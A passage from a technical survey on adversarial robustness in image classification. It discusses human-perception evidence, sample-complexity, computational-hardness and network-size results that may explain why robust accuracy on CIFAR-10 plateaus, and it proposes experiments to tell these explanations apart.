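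Human vision therefore does not prove that high robust accuracy is possible on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The three participants classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, and attacks designed against the participants themselves could only lower that figure. Nobody knows whether they would still beat the best network's 75%. The argument from human vision is more convincing for much smaller budgets, where people can barely see the change, but it is also untested there against attacks designed for people.

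### How separated classes can have ambiguous images between them

An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can turn two images into the same picture only if they are at most 16/255 apart. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are more than three times that far apart. Yet the same budget can turn an image of a horse into one that people call a dog. Both findings can be true because the dataset doesn't have to contain a dog image that resembles the altered horse.

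Suppose a photograph of a horse changes gradually into the nearest photograph of a dog. At some point people must stop calling it a horse. If they stop within the first 8 colour steps, an attacker can make people see something other than a horse, however far away the dog photograph is. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which a ten-iteration attack, of the kind used in adversarial training, turned a horse into a picture that could be either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still label that picture "horse".

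Ambiguous pictures force a large error on a benchmark only if the photographs an attacker could turn into them commonly include both classes. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 photographs that could be turned into a particular ambiguous picture show horses. A classifier that answers "horse" for that picture fails on only one in 1,000 of them, even if most people would call the picture a dog. The distances between sampled images can't rule out that photographs of both classes are common near ambiguous pictures, and the human test didn't measure whether they are.

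The definition of a successful attack also matters. If people's judgement determines the true class, a classifier that always agrees with them has no adversarial risk under the error-region definition. The same classifier could score no more than about 90% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which uses the original labels, and people would consider some of its supposed mistakes correct.

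## Why training may miss a robust classifier that exists

Even if a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 exists, training may not find it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Later papers added the possibility that networks are too small, or have the wrong form, to represent a robust classifier. Theorems show that data, computation and network size can each be an obstacle on some task, but it is much harder to establish whether any of them is the obstacle on photographs.

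### Data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes with opposite means. Suppose each input has 10,000 values, each with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 6. It is hard to tell the class from a single value, but the sum of all 10,000 almost always identifies it.

A classifier that uses a single labelled example as its weights has an error of only about 0.3% without an attack. If an ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by up to 0.5, this classifier fails on nearly every input, while the ideal classifier, which weights all values equally, still makes almost no mistakes. The one-example classifier's weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 4.9 instead of 1, and the attacker gains from every weight whether or not it carries information. Averaging about 15 examples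 cancels enough of the noise to bring the error under attack down to 1%.

When each input has n values and the standard deviation is proportional to n^(1/4), one example is enough for ordinary learning, but learning to resist attacks of size ε takes on the order of ε²√n examples, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm has an expected error of nearly 1/2 under attack. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.

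How much more data a robust classifier needs depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to 1 or −1 first removes the need for extra examples. Rounding also greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with fewer training examples than robust accuracy did.

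A theorem in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) seems to contradict the Gaussian example. It shows that requiring robustness increases the worst-case number of training examples by at most a constant factor. If some classifier in a collection of VC dimension V is perfectly robust, then on the order of V/η examples are enough to reach an error of η under attack, for any distribution and any kind of attack. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had proved the result for this perfectly robust case slightly earlier, by a different method.

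The two results are consistent because the 2026 theorem limits the number of examples needed for the hardest distribution and does not cover how many extra examples robust learning needs on an easy one. Linear classifiers on n values have a VC dimension of about n, so ordinary learning needs on the order of n examples for the hardest distribution. The Gaussian example is an unusually easy distribution, where ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √n, which is still far fewer than n.

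The method behind the theorem also takes a majority vote of several classifiers, whereas standard adversarial training fits only one. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that fitting one classifier robustly to the training data can fail however much data there is, even if V is 1, because the classifier may err on some altered version of almost every new input. Classifiers fitted to different training samples err on different versions, so a majority vote can classify every version correctly.

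Hanneke and Shaeiri take a vote among classifiers trained on random subsets that keep each example with probability 1/2. Suppose that, when each example is left out in turn, the vote fails on q of them, and fix an altered version of each that the vote gets wrong. A classifier trained on an example gets all its altered versions right, so it can err only on examples that its subset omitted. Any particular combination of r errors therefore comes from at most a fraction 2^(−r) of the subsets. Since the vote fails on all q examples, many subsets must produce at least q/5 errors, which requires exponentially many different combinations. A collection of classifiers with VC dimension V can't produce that many unless q is at most 60V.

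The guarantee can't be obtained for CIFAR-10, because a large network's VC dimension, V, runs into the millions and there are only 50,000 training photographs. The proof also assumes that each training run finds the best possible robust fit, which adversarial training only approximates. Montasser proved that some collections of classifiers need about 2^(V+1) runs, regardless of the amount of data, though half-spaces need only on the order of V.

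*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* replaces the fixed collection of classifiers with assumptions about smoothness. In a simple case, where class probabilities change at a bounded rate and few inputs are close to a tie, the best achievable excess error after m examples is of order

$$m^{-2/(n+2)}+\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the ℓ2 budget. More data reduces the first term. In the worst case the second remains even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly.

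With 3,072 values per image, halving the first term would take about 10⁴⁶³ times as many images. But the same term gives the rate for ordinary learning, and ordinary networks reach 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so photographs must have structure that makes learning much easier than the theorem assumes. The theorem also requires inputs to fill the whole cube, and photographs occupy almost none of it.

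### Computation

Finding a robust classifier may be computationally infeasible even with enough data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn showed that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to identify one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But checking all the candidates can take exponential time.

They also constructed a task where a large class of algorithms cannot avoid this. The inputs look like Gaussian noise, but the two classes are far apart in a few hidden directions. The distributions along those directions match a Gaussian in so many of their averages that an algorithm relying on averages over the data, such as gradient-based training, needs exponentially many averages to find the directions. A simple linear classifier still separates the classes when there is no attacker.

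Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) extended the hardness result to all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption, in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. In their task, the first bit of each input gives the label. The remaining bits are truly random in one class and come from a pseudorandom generator in the other. Reading the first bit gives perfect accuracy, but an attacker can set it to 0. A robust classifier must then distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones, which is infeasible without a secret key. Someone with the key could build an efficient robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can learn one from examples.

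That classifier is efficient only if the attacker flips a few bits. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) uses error-correcting codes to build a similar task whose robust classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits. In another of the paper's tasks, robust classifiers exist but all are too slow to run. In a third, an algorithm can easily learn to generate new labelled examples but cannot learn a robust classifier, so a good image generator doesn't guarantee that robust training is feasible.

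Degwekar and colleagues doubt that classifying photographs is a task with an efficient robust classifier that cannot be learned. They proved that any such task could be used to build one-way functions, a basic ingredient of encryption, and they would be surprised to find those in image classification. However, they call a task unlearnable only if one efficient attack reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Robust training could be very difficult without meeting that definition.

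CIFAR-10 at 8/255 does not appear to meet it, since the best networks keep about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack, while guessing would give 10%. Computational limits could still prevent progress on the remaining 25%.

Limited computing power can also hinder the attacker. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, took a task with a vulnerable classifier and attached a digital signature to every input. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Adversarial examples still exist, but to use one an attacker must forge a signature, which is computationally infeasible. They also built a task in which the classifier can't reject inputs. Efficient attackers almost never succeed on it, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed about half the time.

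Intrinsic robustness counts every adversarial example, including those nobody could find, so a classifier's accuracy against all practical attacks could in principle exceed a task's intrinsic robustness. Garg and colleagues leave open whether this can happen with images. Earlier defences that merely obstructed the gradient failed, which is discouraging.

### The size and form of the network

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network with about mn weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can robustly classify m well-separated training images with n input values each. For CIFAR-10, mn is about 154 million, which is within the range of networks in use. But robust accuracy on new images can require a network whose size grows exponentially with n, even if a flat boundary separates the classes.

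The proof places inputs on a grid in all coordinates but the last, and sets the last coordinate slightly above or below 1/2 according to the input's label. A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is perfectly accurate, but an attacker can reset that coordinate to 1/2. A robust classifier must therefore store the label of every grid point. Because the labels are arbitrary, some labellings require an enormous network to store, and no learner could predict the label of an unseen grid point. The theorem doesn't show that image classifiers must be this large, because the labels of photographs follow patterns that networks can learn.

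If the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension k, the required size grows exponentially in k instead of n. At the separation measured in CIFAR-10, 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, the lower bound on size is uninformative unless k is above about 138. Estimates of k for ImageNet are between about 30 and 40. The matching upper bound assumes that the attacker stays on the surface, but benchmark attackers can leave it.

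Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, found a milder requirement. A function's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output can change with the input. Suppose a model with p parameters fits m noisy labels more closely than the noise level, and inputs have length about 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

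$$\sqrt{\frac{mn}{p}}.$$

The proof uses concentration of measure. A function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most of a concentrated distribution, so the chance that it fits m random labels is at most about exp(−mn/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, and one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about mn/L². A smooth fit therefore takes about n times as many parameters as an ordinary one.

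In a section they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models may need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They replaced the pixel count in their law with a much smaller effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST they used a range of 15 to 150. The same range would give CIFAR-10 a requirement of 0.75 to 7.5 million parameters, and Bartoldson and colleagues have trained networks with up to 316 million. By this measure, a lack of parameters doesn't explain the remaining errors. The law also concerns fit to the training data and smoothness in the ℓ2 norm, not robust accuracy on new images.

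The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit also depends on how strongly the data concentrate. Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extended the law to distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original bound still holds if the model has at most about 16 parameters per training example, or about 800,000 parameters for CIFAR-10. For larger models, Peter's bound is weaker and requires only about m√n parameters for a smooth fit, instead of mn.

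Adding parameters doesn't make every kind of model robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Simone Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network, stay sensitive to small input changes however many parameters they have. Another type of model in the same study becomes robust once it has about mn parameters.

Convolutional networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) studies networks with random weights. Applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and random weights are equally likely in every orientation. For suitable activation functions, half of all such rotations of an input therefore make the output positive and half make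 it negative. Rotations exhibit concentration of measure, so a small rotation is usually enough to change the output's sign.

The size of the change that the theorem guarantees depends on the number of channels, and a colour image has only three. With four channels, the change would be more than one and a half times as long as the image itself. If the first layer instead connects to all 3,072 values, the theorem gives a 90% chance of an adversarial example within 18% of the image's length. For a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, that is an ℓ2 distance of 4.9, about ten times the benchmark budget. The theorem covers untrained networks, so it doesn't show whether training can produce a robust one.

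### Telling the obstacles apart on CIFAR-10

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues noted a large gap between training and test accuracy under attack, and suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. The later gains from training on synthetic images are a good test of this suggestion, because the image generator needs no extra photographs.

A generator cannot add information about the world that its training photographs lacked, so those photographs must have contained enough information for about 74% robust accuracy. A lower bound like the one for the Gaussian example applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a generator first, so no such bound can explain why earlier results were lower. Such a bound could still limit progress beyond 74%.

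Training on more real images would test whether a lack of information still limits robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts, one measuring accuracy and the other measuring whether predictions stay stable. The second part needs no labels, and training it on unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A more direct experiment would fix the network and the number of synthetic images, and vary only the number of real photographs used to train the generator and the classifier. If robust accuracy kept rising with more photographs, information would still be scarce.

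Researchers running such an experiment should track robust accuracy rather than the gap between robust and ordinary networks in error on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more data can widen this gap in simple Gaussian and binary models.

Measuring the error under attack on the training images can help show whether a network is too small. Yang and colleagues showed that a standard network can fit CIFAR-10's own images robustly, but robustness on all photographs may require a larger one. If a network cannot fit hundreds of millions of synthetic images under attack, it may be too small, in which case enlarging it should reduce its training error. If a larger network doesn't reduce the error, the optimisation method is the more likely cause.

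The voting theorems suggest another experiment, in which researchers could adversarially train several networks on random halves of the data, attack their combined vote, and compare it with a single network that used the same total computation. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether this would improve robustness on new images. An improvement would suggest that a single network's robust errors vary with its training sample, which we would not expect if the errors came from a shortage of information or a limit set by the task.

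Computational hardness is the most difficult explanation to test. Experiments cannot confirm it, because every known algorithm would also fail if a good one existed but nobody had found it. Better algorithms can rule it out for a given level of robust accuracy by reaching that level, as training with synthetic data did for levels up to about 74%.
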